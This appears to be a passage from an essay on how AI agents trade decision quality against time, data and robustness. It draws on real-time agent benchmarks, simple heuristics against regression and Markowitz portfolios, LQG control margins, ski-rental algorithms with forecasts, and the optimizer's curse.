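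The drawback is a bias towards extreme outcomes. When the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the average estimate of A from 20 draws is about 4.4 instead of 4.99. From a single draw it is about −2,500, because half the time the agent sees only a disaster, and weighting cannot correct an average of one outcome. Lieder and colleagues accept the bias because the estimates vary much less from one set of draws to the next. They also suggest that the bias explains why people overestimate how often extreme events happen.

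To use this method, the agent must already have the disaster on its list of outcomes and have a rough idea of its probability to set the weights. With only two outcomes, an agent that knew this much could calculate the expected utility directly, so sampling is useful mainly when there are too many outcomes to add up. An engineer could easily tell a language model to imagine the worst, but if half of the imagined runs end in disaster and the model doesn't correct for this, it will reject A even when the true risk is one in a billion.

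### Language models against a running clock

So far the agent has been free to choose when to stop thinking, but in practice the situation may change while it thinks. Many tests of AI agents don't reveal this problem because the software waits for the agent's next move.

*GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) presents 100 small visual games that keep running. In one, the agent must enter a code on an on-screen keyboard whose keys keep moving, so a click may land where a key used to be. The same game can run at normal speed, in slow motion, or with a pause that lasts until the agent acts. Coding agents wrote the games, and each game comes with a program that uses its internal data to show that a solution exists. The table gives the pass rates of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at two levels of reasoning effort.

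| Speed of the game | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

At the highest effort, the model passed 48 per cent of the games when they ran 16 times slower than normal, so it could do much of what the games required, but not quickly enough at normal speed. Extra effort raised the pass rate by 17 percentage points when the game paused for the model, but by only one point when it didn't. At normal speed, it also raised the average cost of an attempt from $2.76 to $4.50. The one-point gain amounts to a difference of one game, which could easily be chance. If that gain is real, 100 attempts would cost $174 more and produce one more success, so the extra effort is worth buying only if a success is worth more than $174.

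One of the researchers, who had not seen the games before, passed 9 of 20 chosen at random, in an average of 2.2 minutes each. This is only one person's result, but it shows that the games are not impossible at normal speed.

*REALTIME-BENCH* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 tasks, including a live auction on an imitation website and a game of Snake. The best success rate was 44 per cent, and no model completed more than 36 per cent of the tasks in all three attempts. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the environment paused and 14 per cent when it kept running.

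Some of that drop could come from slow servers rather than the model. Tang and colleagues therefore added a clock that advances by one second for every 64 tokens a model writes. On this clock, Claude Opus 5 did worse when it thought more, completing 44 per cent of the tasks with low effort and 30 per cent with high effort. Kimi-K3 improved from 24 per cent with low effort to 36 per cent with high effort. When the environment paused, all six models in this comparison did better with high effort. A developer therefore can't choose an effort level from results on paused tasks, and may need to test each model at the speed of the actual job.

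Models also failed to shorten their thinking when a deadline was close. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit and then kept rechecking coordinates until 12.5 seconds had passed. An AI judge attributed 19 per cent of all failed attempts to misjudging how long to think, as in this case, and another 13 per cent to acting when the model should have waited or waiting when it should have acted. Fast models rarely thought for too long, but they more often misjudged when to act.

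### Late answers and wrong answers

An agent that fails under time pressure may have decided too late, in which case faster hardware helps, or decided badly, in which case better training helps.

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) separates late answers from wrong ones for software that keeps applying a model's latest answer until a new one arrives. In one example, a call centre must stop recording while a customer reads out card details. If the model takes two seconds to notice, the recorder captures two seconds of card numbers, even though the model's answer was right for what it had heard. Lin and Wang measure the share of time during which the decision in force is correct. If the right decision changes 20 times in two minutes and a model always answers correctly but takes 2.35 seconds each time, its decision is out of date for 47 of the 120 seconds and it scores 61 per cent.

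The test used eight invented scenarios from software debugging, an assembly line, customer support and voice control of a presentation. New information arrived at intervals of half a second to eight seconds, and the scores are averages over that range. GPT-6 Astra at low effort gave the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time when lateness didn't count. When it did count, the right decision was in force only 49.5 per cent of the time, almost entirely because the model's answers were out of date. Two smaller OpenAI models at low effort lost 42 and 43 per cent of the time to outdated answers. Jev, a commercial model that picks from set options in about a quarter of a second, scored 58.5 per cent, losing only about 4 per cent of the time to outdated answers and 35 per cent to wrong ones.

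Turning off reasoning made both smaller OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, faster. Terra was still right 82 per cent of the time when lateness didn't count, and its score in force rose from 52 to 55.5 per cent. Luna's accuracy on the same measure fell from 90 to 43.5 per cent, and its score in force fell from 45.5 to 31 per cent. The ranking also depends on how fast the situation changes. With eight seconds between updates, Astra was the best of the six main settings at 87.5 per cent.

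Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, isolated the effect of delay. They trained a small neural network to imitate a scripted player of the shooting game Doom. They then made the scripted player wait for the network's answer before every move, ignore it, and choose its own move. Any drop in the script's score must come from waiting, and any remaining gap between the delayed script and the network must come from worse decisions (or from the network's coarser description of the scene, which had no measurable effect).

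In the first study, the script hit with 95.5 per cent of its shots when it did not wait and 86.8 per cent when it did, while the network hit with 80 per cent. Waiting accounted for 8.7 percentage points of the network's shortfall, and worse decisions for 6.8. On a second computer with steadier timing, waiting no longer lowered the hit rate, but worse decisions still lowered it by 5.6 points. So lateness can depend on the machine as much as on the decider. Training the network further on situations from its own play improved its decisions on both machines but could not make them earlier.

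Shin and colleagues repeated the test on a simulated conveyor belt, where a part passes inspection by default unless a decision arrives within 400 milliseconds. With no added delay, the network let through 11.2 per cent of defective parts and cost 0.84 more per part than an inspector program with perfect information. With a delay of 400 milliseconds or more, the network and the program both let every part through and cost 7.52 per part, so improving the network's judgement would not have helped. The network is far simpler than a language model, so these loss figures don't carry over, but the method could work for any decider that can be compared with a good scripted player.

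### Pairing a fast model with a slow one

A designer might combine a fast model that decides badly with a better one that decides late. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, using three games in which an agent crosses a busy road, steers a growing snake or cooks with a partner. The games advance one step after a set number of tokens. If the agent hasn't chosen a move by then, it gets a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

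AgileThinker runs two models at once. The slow model works on a long plan without interruption. Near the end of each step, the fast model reads the latest state of the game and what the slow model has written so far, then chooses a move. When the limit per step was cut from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the slow model's score on its own fell from 0.92 out of 1 to 0.05 because it was following outdated plans, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The cut hardly affected the fast model on its own, but as the games became harder its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

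When Wen and colleagues stopped the slow model's reasoning at a token limit so that it would answer in time, it often had no usable move ready and scored 0.01, against 0.39 for the fast model. In the terms of the previous section, the slow model's performance profile stays near zero until it finishes reasoning.

A slow model's answer can also do harm by arriving after the situation has changed. Lin and Wang combined recordings of models run separately to estimate how pairs would perform. With one second between updates, the fast model, Jev, was right 56.7 per cent of the time on its own. When late corrections from the slower model, Terra, could overwrite Jev's newer answers, the pair's accuracy fell to 49.4 per cent. Rejecting any correction based on older information than the current decision restored accuracy to 56.7 per cent. The best pair scored 69.5 per cent, against 63.4 per cent for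 its fast model alone, but nobody has measured whether the two models would slow each other down when run together.

The slow model can also do all its work in advance. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, compared Jev with GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, on six types of game. GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running while the models responded, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Pan and colleagues then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failed games, try out alternatives in paused copies and write instructions for Jev to use in later games. They kept new instructions only if these raised Jev's score on separate practice games. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.2 on games that had not been used in this process, without any help during play.

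GPT-6 Astra did something similar in Aggarwal and Welleck's games when it could write code. It wrote scripts that found the moving keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 per cent. In both cases a slow model designed a heuristic and something faster carried it out. This suits situations that the slow model can foresee, but the prepared instructions may not apply to a costly surprise. None of these tests checks whether the fast component detects when it needs help.

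### Whether reasoning models spend effort where it pays

A reasoning model that followed the value of computation would put its effort where more thinking is likely to improve a valuable result. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this by giving seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each model received all the questions at once, with the points for each, and had one limited token budget for the whole exam. It could answer in any order and skip any question.

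The models mostly worked through the exams from top to bottom. In exams with 20 questions, the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.48, where 0 means no relation and −1 means that later questions always get less. The correlation between effort and points was 0.00 with 5 questions, 0.04 with 10 and 0.11 with 20. The five smaller models did substantial work on 80 per cent of the questions in the shortest exams, but on only 40 per cent in the longest.

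Fan and colleagues also gave each model every question separately, with a generous budget, to see which it could solve. In the ten-question exams that ran from easy to hard, about a third of the reasoning went into questions that the same model had failed even with the generous budget. Telling the models to plan their budget made them spread their effort over more questions, but did not direct more of it to the valuable ones. The order mattered most when easy questions carried the most points. The two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower, on average, when the hard questions came first, because working through those left them short of tokens for the rest.

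*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. Hu and colleagues asked models to find which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. A model can test one pair after another, or go through the observations and rule out every pair that conflicts with them. The models mostly tested pairs when there were few variables, and shifted towards elimination when there were more and it saved work. They shifted less, or not at all, for logical functions where each observation rules out few pairs. Nobody had rewarded the models for saving computation, so Hu and colleagues conclude that efficient use of resources can emerge without such a reward.

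That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment neither charged the models for tokens nor varied the prize, so they had no trade-off to make between the two. They may have learned from human examples which method people use on large puzzles. The two studies are compatible in any case, because a model can choose a sensible method for a problem and still be poor at deciding which problems deserve the effort.

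Models also seem to be bad at giving up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. Both took longer on harder puzzles. But within the same puzzle, people spent longer on attempts that succeeded, while models spent longer on attempts that failed. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the result for models partly reflects differences between models rather than between good and bad runs of the same model. A test of relational reasoning gave a less clear result, and the direction of the effect for models depended on how Wang fitted the data.

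If the pattern holds, long reasoning by a model is a warning sign. An operator could set a limit at which the system stops and passes the case to a person, instead of giving it more time because the stakes are high. This is consistent with the value of computation, which depends on how likely more thinking is to help as well as on how serious an error would be.

### When every failure counts the same

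Nearly all of these tests give every failure equal weight. Lin and Wang say that their measure weights every moment equally and that unequal consequences would need a different one. In their call centre, recording a card number for two seconds lowers the score as much as pausing the recorder for two seconds too long. In the chemical plant, equal weighting can hide a large difference in losses. Suppose two controllers are each wrong for 100 minutes out of 1,000, and each minute of running through a hazard causes a loss of 99, while each minute of needless shutdown causes a loss of 1. If one controller makes only the first mistake and the other only the second, their losses are 9,900 and 100, although both are right 90 per cent of the time.

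The tests also don't vary the penalty for an error while the model is under time pressure. Fan and colleagues varied the points for a right answer, but they didn't penalize wrong answers or set a time limit. The conveyor test did penalize errors, but it used a small network. So there is no direct evidence on whether a language model under time pressure thinks longer, or switches to a safer choice, when the penalty for a mistake is larger. The failures in these games are also mostly recoverable, since the next attempt starts afresh.

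What happens while the model is still thinking may matter most. In most of the games the last action continues, so the snake keeps moving towards the wall. The designers of a real system can often choose a different default. If the plant shuts down whenever the controller needs more time, a slow answer does no more harm than a false alarm. GPT-6 Astra's results give a rough idea of the benefit. It failed 91 per cent of the time at normal speed and 25 per cent with a pause. If a failure counts as a loss of 100 and stopping everything as a loss of 20, an agent with those failure rates would cut its expected loss from 91 to 45 by stopping. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and the option doesn't help an agent that keeps rechecking its coordinates until time runs out.

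## When ignoring information improves a decision

An agent under time pressure ignores information because using it takes too long. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that ignoring information can also make a decision more accurate, even when thinking takes no time or effort. They call a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which someone uses it.

Ignoring information can improve a decision when the odds must be estimated from limited data, as in most practical problems, because a complex model has more quantities to get wrong. In a lottery with known odds, no shortcut can beat a correct calculation of expected utility.

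### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians explain how a simple rule can win by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the true average and a method's average prediction across many different sets of training data. Variance is how much its predictions change from one set to another. Noise is variation that no method can predict.

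Suppose a delivery company uses two routes. Trips average 30 minutes on one and 34 on the other, but the company doesn't know this. Single trips vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so the noise is 10², or 100. One method predicts the next trip's time from the average of past trips on the same route. A simpler method ignores the route and averages all past trips, so it tends to predict 32 minutes for both and has a bias of 2 minutes.

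| Recorded trips per route | Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Separate averages | 0 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 5 | One average | 4 | 10 | 100 | 114 |
| 50 | Separate averages | 0 | 2 | 100 | 102 |
| 50 | One average | 4 | 1 | 100 | 105 |

With five trips per route, ignoring the route gives better predictions, because one average of ten trips is steadier than two averages of five. With 50, the bias from ignoring the route matters more, and averaging each route separately gives better predictions. The better method changes between 12 and 13 trips per route.

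A better prediction doesn't always lead to a better decision, however. If the company wants to know which route is faster, a single average for both is useless. Choosing the route with the lower separate average is right about 74 per cent of the time, even with only five trips on each, assuming that trip times follow a bell curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formula above applies to squared error, and that the right measure of error depends on the kind of inference and its stakes. If every wrong answer counts the same, bias and variance no longer add up this way. In the chemical plant, where the threshold for a shutdown is a risk of 0.01, a controller that always estimates a true risk of 0.02 as 0.005 never shuts the plant down when it should. If its estimates varied more around the same average, it would sometimes make the right decision.

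### Take-the-best against regression

Take-the-best is a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are facts that point one way or the other, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. The validity of a cue is how often it points to the right answer when it distinguishes between the two. The rule has three steps:

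1. Look up the most valid cue.
2. If it doesn't distinguish between the two cities, go on to the next most valid cue.
3. As soon as a cue does distinguish between them, choose the city it favours and ignore the remaining cues. If none does, guess.

Linear regression instead weights every cue and adds up the results. If the weights are 4, 2 and 1, it agrees with take-the-best whenever a cue distinguishes between the cities, because the later cues together cannot outweigh an earlier one. If the weights are 3, 2 and 2, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first, and take-the-best will sometimes go wrong by ignoring them.

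In 1999, Jean Czerlinski and colleagues compared such rules with regression on many data sets, fitting each method to part of the data and testing it on the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take-the-best outperformed regression in tests of this kind, particularly when there was little data to learn from, while looking up fewer than three cues on average. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, also beat regression. Take-the-best ignores some cues and tallying ignores how much each one matters, so more than one way of ignoring information can beat regression.

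In 2021 Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested an even simpler rule against Google Flu Trends, which used internet searches to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The rule used a single data point, predicting that the rate of these visits would be the same as the most recent one on record, and they reported that it was more accurate than Google's system. But if the rate doubles every week at the start of an epidemic, a forecast based on last week's figure is always half the true one, just when hospitals most need a good forecast.

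### Dividing a portfolio equally

An investor with N assets can put 1/N of the money in each. The main alternative, which Harry Markowitz developed in 1952, is to estimate each asset's expected return and how the returns vary together, then calculate the best balance of return and risk. For 25 assets, this means estimating 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared equal division with 14 other models on seven sets of monthly returns. They used the previous 60 or 120 months of returns to set each model's portfolio for the next month, then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of this excess return. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the data sets. The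 "with hindsight" column shows the ratio Markowitz's method would have achieved using the actual averages and covariances for the whole period.

| Assets | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, past data only | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| US stock sectors | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

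The ideal portfolio was far better than equal division, but the one calculated from past data was far worse. None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal division on the Sharpe ratio or the other two measures, one of which was the amount of trading required.

DeMiguel and colleagues explain the failure with an example of two nearly identical assets. Both have an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor overestimates the first return by one percentage point, at 9 per cent, Markowitz's method puts 635 per cent of the money in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second (borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first). The portfolio's true expected return is still 8 per cent, but its standard deviation rises from 20 to 26 per cent.

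Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 with 50, assuming figures typical of the US stock market. The published version of the study by DeMiguel and colleagues, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), gives similar figures for variants of the method designed to cope with estimation error. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a popular account in which an investor with 50 assets must wait "about five hundred years" before the complex method wins, and warns that the research behind it is messier. DeMiguel and colleagues expect optimising models to do better when there are few assets, a long record, and a large true advantage over equal division. They say they used equal division as a benchmark and weren't recommending it.

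### Stronger rivals and the choice of rule

The basic form of Markowitz's method is a weak benchmark, and some better methods did about as well as equal division. One ignored expected returns, used only the variances and covariances, and banned negative holdings. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal division in four of the six data sets for which DeMiguel and colleagues reported results, though most of the differences could have been chance. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* argues for an intermediate model, which uses each asset's volatility but ignores how the assets move together. The original tests of take-the-best left out standard machine-learning methods, and in 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues found that these performed just as well.

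Regularisation, which keeps a complex model from fitting its data too closely, explains much of this. In the delivery example, the company could start from the average of all trips and move each route's prediction part of the way towards that route's own average. The simple rule is the extreme case in which the predictions don't move at all. Moving halfway gives an expected squared error of 113.5 with five trips per route, better than either original method. With 50 trips the error is 102.25, almost as good as separate averages. The best move is 29 per cent of the way with five trips and 80 per cent with 50, which gives errors of 112.9 and 101.8. With regularisation, the company can still see which route looks faster.

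But regularisation has to be strong enough to help much. One of the 14 portfolio models pulled its estimates of expected return towards a common value, but did only slightly better than Markowitz's basic method because it still relied too much on the original estimates.

These results show equal division and take-the-best beating other methods that people could actually use, not the ideal standard. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't make a lone decision-maker worse off in expectation, if the decision-maker has definite probabilities and uses the information correctly. An agent that already knew how much routes tend to differ would know how far to trust five trips, and would have no reason to ignore which route those trips were on.

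Choosing a rule also takes data and effort. Take-the-best, for example, needs the cues ranked by validity, and a count of the cues looked up leaves out the work of ranking them. The right choice also depends on facts that may be unknown, such as how much the average times on the two routes differ. If they differed by 10 minutes instead of 4, ignoring the route would give better predictions only with a single recorded trip per route. A developer can test several rules on data held back from training, but this takes more data, and the test is useful only if future cases resemble that data.

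### Simple rules in an AI household assistant

Few designers of AI agents use these heuristics deliberately. *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) describes an exception, an agent that has to work with unfamiliar partners. The agent learns from limited data to predict its partners' actions, using sets of short decision trees like the one for heart-attack patients.

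Fu and Sridharan (2026), in *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, use simple rules to interpret vague requests in a simulated home with 66 objects. In one example, the agent hears only "Could you switch on…" after an earlier request, "Put the book on the table". It rules out everything that can't be switched on, which leaves a lamp, a television and a microwave. It then scores each one on how well it fits the previous activity, how recently the user mentioned it and what this user tends to do, and adds up the scores with fixed weights. The lamp gets 0.42 and the television 0.24. The agent acts if the best score is at least 25 per cent higher than the next, and otherwise asks the user.

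When it had to choose without asking, the simple agent picked the right object 62.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, had the same history of each user's requests and was right 30.9 per cent of the time, or 35.9 per cent when the impossible objects had already been removed. When asking was allowed, the simple agent asked less often (27 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for GPT-5.1) and was more accurate when it chose.

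The gain came largely from a good description of the environment, not from the simple scoring alone. When Fu and Sridharan tested a version that added up the same three scores but recorded the user's habits by type of object, it was right only 25.7 per cent of the time. The full agent describes objects by shared features, such as giving off light, so it can apply what it learned about a lamp to a chandelier. But a rule that suits one environment can do more harm than good in another. When the researchers gave the agent a different user's history, its accuracy fell to 16.0 per cent, below the 26.4 per cent it achieved with no history.

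A wrong guess in these tests means fetching the wrong fruit or switching on the wrong appliance. The 25 per cent margin is the same for every request, so the agent would need no more evidence to turn on an empty microwave than to turn on a lamp. In a real home, the margin should depend on how much harm a mistake could do.

### When the ignored cue signals the disaster

Most of these tests measure average accuracy, which is a poor guide to rare large losses. Suppose the chemical plant has a gas detector that catches every leak but also gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of safe days. A dangerous leak happens on one day in 1,000, and no other sensor detects it. As before, a miss counts as a loss of 99 and a needless shutdown as a loss of 1.

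| Rule | Correct days in 1,000 | Expected loss over 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the detector | 999 | 99 |
| Shut down when it sounds | about 990 | about 10 |

Ignoring the detector is more accurate but costs about ten times as much. A developer who chose cues by accuracy would leave the detector out. Even one who considered losses might do the same after 500 days of data, because there is a 61 per cent chance that those days would include no leak.

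The mistake comes from how the developer chose the cues, and a complex model trained for accuracy on the same data could make it too. A simple rule can avoid it by checking the detector first and shutting the plant down whenever it sounds, whatever the other sensors show. This works only if someone knows that a leak is dangerous before one appears in the data.

Complex methods can also make rare losses worse. An investor with 635 per cent of their money in one asset and −535 per cent in the other would lose everything if the first fell 16 per cent and the second kept its value. An investor with half in each would lose 8 per cent. Equal division offers some protection because a wrong estimate can't lead to an extreme bet.

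Some heuristics work in emergencies because they rely on something more dependable than past data, such as geometry. Baseball players catch a fly ball by adjusting their running speed to keep the ball at a constant angle in their view. The pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 used the same rule to work out that they couldn't reach a runway. They could ignore most of what determines a glide path because the geometry behind the rule is the same on every flight. This is one case, and people remember it because it ended well, but it suggests asking why a rule works before trusting it in a situation that nobody can test in advance.

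### Ignoring remote consequences

Ignoring possible disasters may be reasonable when nobody can tell which choice makes them more likely. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from the view that most of an option's expected value usually lies in its effects on the distant future, because so many people may live then. Getting up early, for example, might make a day more productive and slightly change the course of history, but nobody knows whether the change would be for better or worse. A person could spend years trying to work it out and might never find a reason to choose either way.

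They consider several solutions and reject them. Gathering more evidence takes time and has unknown long-term effects. Assigning exact probabilities makes the choice depend on differences nobody can judge, such as whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe and staying in bed a 10⁻¹⁴ chance. Ignoring all probabilities below some limit doesn't help much, because nobody can tell which side of the limit these chances fall on.

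Their own solution relies on Simon's distinction between judging an act and judging the procedure for choosing it. We may not know which act is best, but we can often say how someone should decide. They give three examples:

- With a billion dollars to give away, a donor should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of long-term effects.
- With $500, the donor should let a larger organisation decide if possible, or else make a quick comparison using simple models.
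- When deciding whether to get out of bed, a person should gather no evidence and consider only the near future.

One reason to ignore a decision's long-term effects is that a small decision doesn't justify years of modelling. Including them could also make the decision worse, even if the modelling took no effort. A model of the distant future needs many variables and many assumptions that the evidence doesn't settle, and nobody can check its predictions against results, so the variance it adds could outweigh the bias it removes.

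This is compatible with using the gas detector. The detector gives a clear signal about a known danger, and engineers can measure how often it is wrong. A person has no comparable signal of how getting up early will affect the distant future. A consequence, remote or not, is worth considering only if thinking about it could improve the choice.

Thorstad and Mogensen limit their argument to ordinary decisions and think that high stakes usually call for detailed models. They support this view mainly with intuitions about the three examples. Higher stakes justify more effort, but they don't make a model of the distant future easier to test, so the problem of variance remains. A billion-dollar donor could build a very detailed model and still make the same kind of mistake as the investor who put 635 per cent in one asset.

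It is also less clear what counts as a small decision for an AI system, because a developer can use the same rule in millions of cases, and a tiny risk in each can add up to a likely accident. Each decision can still be quick, but the developer should study the rule much more carefully than any single use would justify, because choosing it means accepting the combined risk of all its uses.

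## Trading optimal performance for robustness

A developer who studies a rule before using it in millions of cases has to rely on a model of those cases, and the model will be wrong somewhere. Robustness is how well a procedure performs when its model, data or predictions are wrong. The best procedure under a model can have very little robustness, because optimisation fits the procedure to everything in the model, including the parts that are false.

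### An optimal controller with no safety margin

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is a standard way to steer a machine with noisy sensors. It assumes that the machine responds linearly to commands, that disturbances follow a bell curve, and that the goal is to minimize a sum of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. Under these assumptions, engineers can calculate the optimal controller exactly. The controller estimates the machine's state with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the model's prediction, and multiplies the estimate by fixed numbers to get the next command.

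If the controller could measure the state exactly, the optimal design would be guaranteed to keep the machine stable even if commands had anywhere from half to twice the effect that the model assumed. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that the optimal design has no such guaranteed margin when the controller has to use a filter to estimate the state.

Doyle's counterexample is a small unstable machine with two state variables. Let q be the penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and σ the strength of the disturbances relative to the noise in the measurements. Let m be the actual effect of a command divided by the effect in the model, so m = 1 if the model is right. The optimal design depends on two numbers, f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), and the machine can be stable only if

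1 + (1 − m) × d × f > 0, which means m < 1 + 1/(d × f).

With q and σ both equal to 1, d × f is about 17.9, so the machine becomes unstable if commands are 5.6 per cent stronger than expected. With both at 100 the limit is 0.67 per cent, and with both at 10,000 it is 0.01 per cent. Few engineers know a machine's response that precisely. With exact measurements and q = 1, the same machine would be stable at any command strength above 47 per cent of the expected one, so adding the filter removes that margin.

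Engineers had often raised q or σ hoping to make a design less sensitive to errors, but in this example either change makes it more sensitive. Doyle suggested designing the filter as if there were extra noise. This makes the filter worse according to the model, but the controller may then tolerate a larger error in the model. The counterexample shows that optimality alone guarantees no margin, so engineers have to check each design's, though some LQG controllers may be robust.

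### The price of distrusting a forecast

In some simpler problems, one can calculate exactly how much performance must be given up for a given amount of robustness. For example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. A company faces the same choice when it can rent cloud servers or buy its own machines. With hindsight, the lowest possible cost is the number of days in the season or 100, whichever is less.

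Without a forecast, the skier can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. This never costs more than 199, about twice the lowest possible cost, and no fixed rule has a better worst case. When a forecasting system predicts a long season, buying at once is optimal if the forecast is right, but costs 100 times as much as renting if the season lasts one day. Trusting a forecast of a short season can waste even more money. If the season lasts 10,000 days, a skier who rents throughout pays 10,000 instead of 100.

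*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) proposes a rule with a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that sets how much the skier distrusts the forecast. If b is the price of buying, the skier buys on day λb when the forecast is for at least b days of skiing, and on day b/λ when it is for fewer. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 50 in the first case and day 200 in the second.

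The bounds follow from four cases. Ignoring the rounding of a day, they are:

- The forecast is long and right. The skier rents until day λb and then buys, paying λb + b. The lowest possible cost is b, so the ratio is 1 + λ.
- The forecast is long and wrong. The worst season ends on the day the skier buys. The skier pays λb + b and could have paid λb, so the ratio is 1 + 1/λ.
- The forecast is short and right. The skier rents throughout, which is optimal.
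- The forecast is short and wrong. The worst season lasts at least until day b/λ. The skier pays b/λ + b and could have paid b, so the ratio is again 1 + 1/λ.

With λ = 0.5, the skier pays at most about 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right and 3 times if it is wrong. Kumar and colleagues use "consistency" for the bound when the forecast is perfect and "robustness" for the bound that holds for any forecast.

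| λ | Bound if the forecast is right | Bound if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

No choice of buying day avoids this trade-off. To pay at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost when a long forecast is right, the skier must buy by about day λb. If the season ends that day, the skier pays about 1 + 1/λ times the lowest cost. Choosing the day at random improves the average. With λ = 0.5, the randomised rule that Kumar and colleagues analyse lowers the two bounds to about 1.27 and 2.61. But after a long forecast, the rule has a 1.5 per cent chance of buying on the first day. If the season lasts one day, the average cost is about 2.5 times the lowest, while one skier in 65 pays 100 times the lowest. A bound on the average therefore gives little protection to someone who makes the choice only once.

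These bounds limit a ratio, which may not be what matters. When the season ends on day 50, a skier using λ = 0.5 has paid 149 instead of 50, overspending by 99. Buying at once for a one-day season also wastes 99. Waiting saves money if the season ends before day 50, but if it ends between day 50 and day 99, the skier pays 49 more than by buying at once. The rule limits the actual loss much better after a short forecast. In a 10,000-day season, a skier who follows it overspends by 199, while one who rents to the end overspends by 9,900.

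The rule's main strength is that it needs no information about how reliable the forecast is, but somebody still has to choose λ. A single predicted number doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. The 2026 paper *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* considers, as its title suggests, advice in the form of a probability distribution.

### The optimizer's curse

The skier uses one forecast, but many systems estimate the value of a large number of options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to be chosen. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name for this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler.

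If ten options are equally good and the estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the option that looks best is overrated by 1.54 on average. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three options, 2.51 with a hundred and 3.24 with a thousand, so a more thorough search produces a more exaggerated estimate.

The effect shrinks when one option is truly better. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with varying gaps between their true values. When the gap equals one standard deviation of the errors, the chosen option is overrated by 0.54 and is truly the best 73 per cent of the time. When the gap is three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

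If all the options are equally good, choosing an overrated one causes disappointment but no loss. The loss comes when the agent compares the overrated option with one whose value it knows more accurately. Suppose a safe action is worth exactly 1, and ten untested actions are each worth 0 but have estimates with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that takes the highest estimate picks an untested action 82 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent if there were only one untested action. A planner that generates more ideas can therefore make worse decisions unless it also becomes better at judging them.

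The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand, as the delivery company in the previous section moved each route's average towards the overall one. If the agent expects true values to vary around 0 with a standard deviation of s, and an estimate's error has a standard deviation of e, the agent should multiply the estimate by s²/(s² + e²). When s and e are both 1, the agent halves every estimate of an untested action, and then prefers an untested action to the safe one only 21 per cent of the time.

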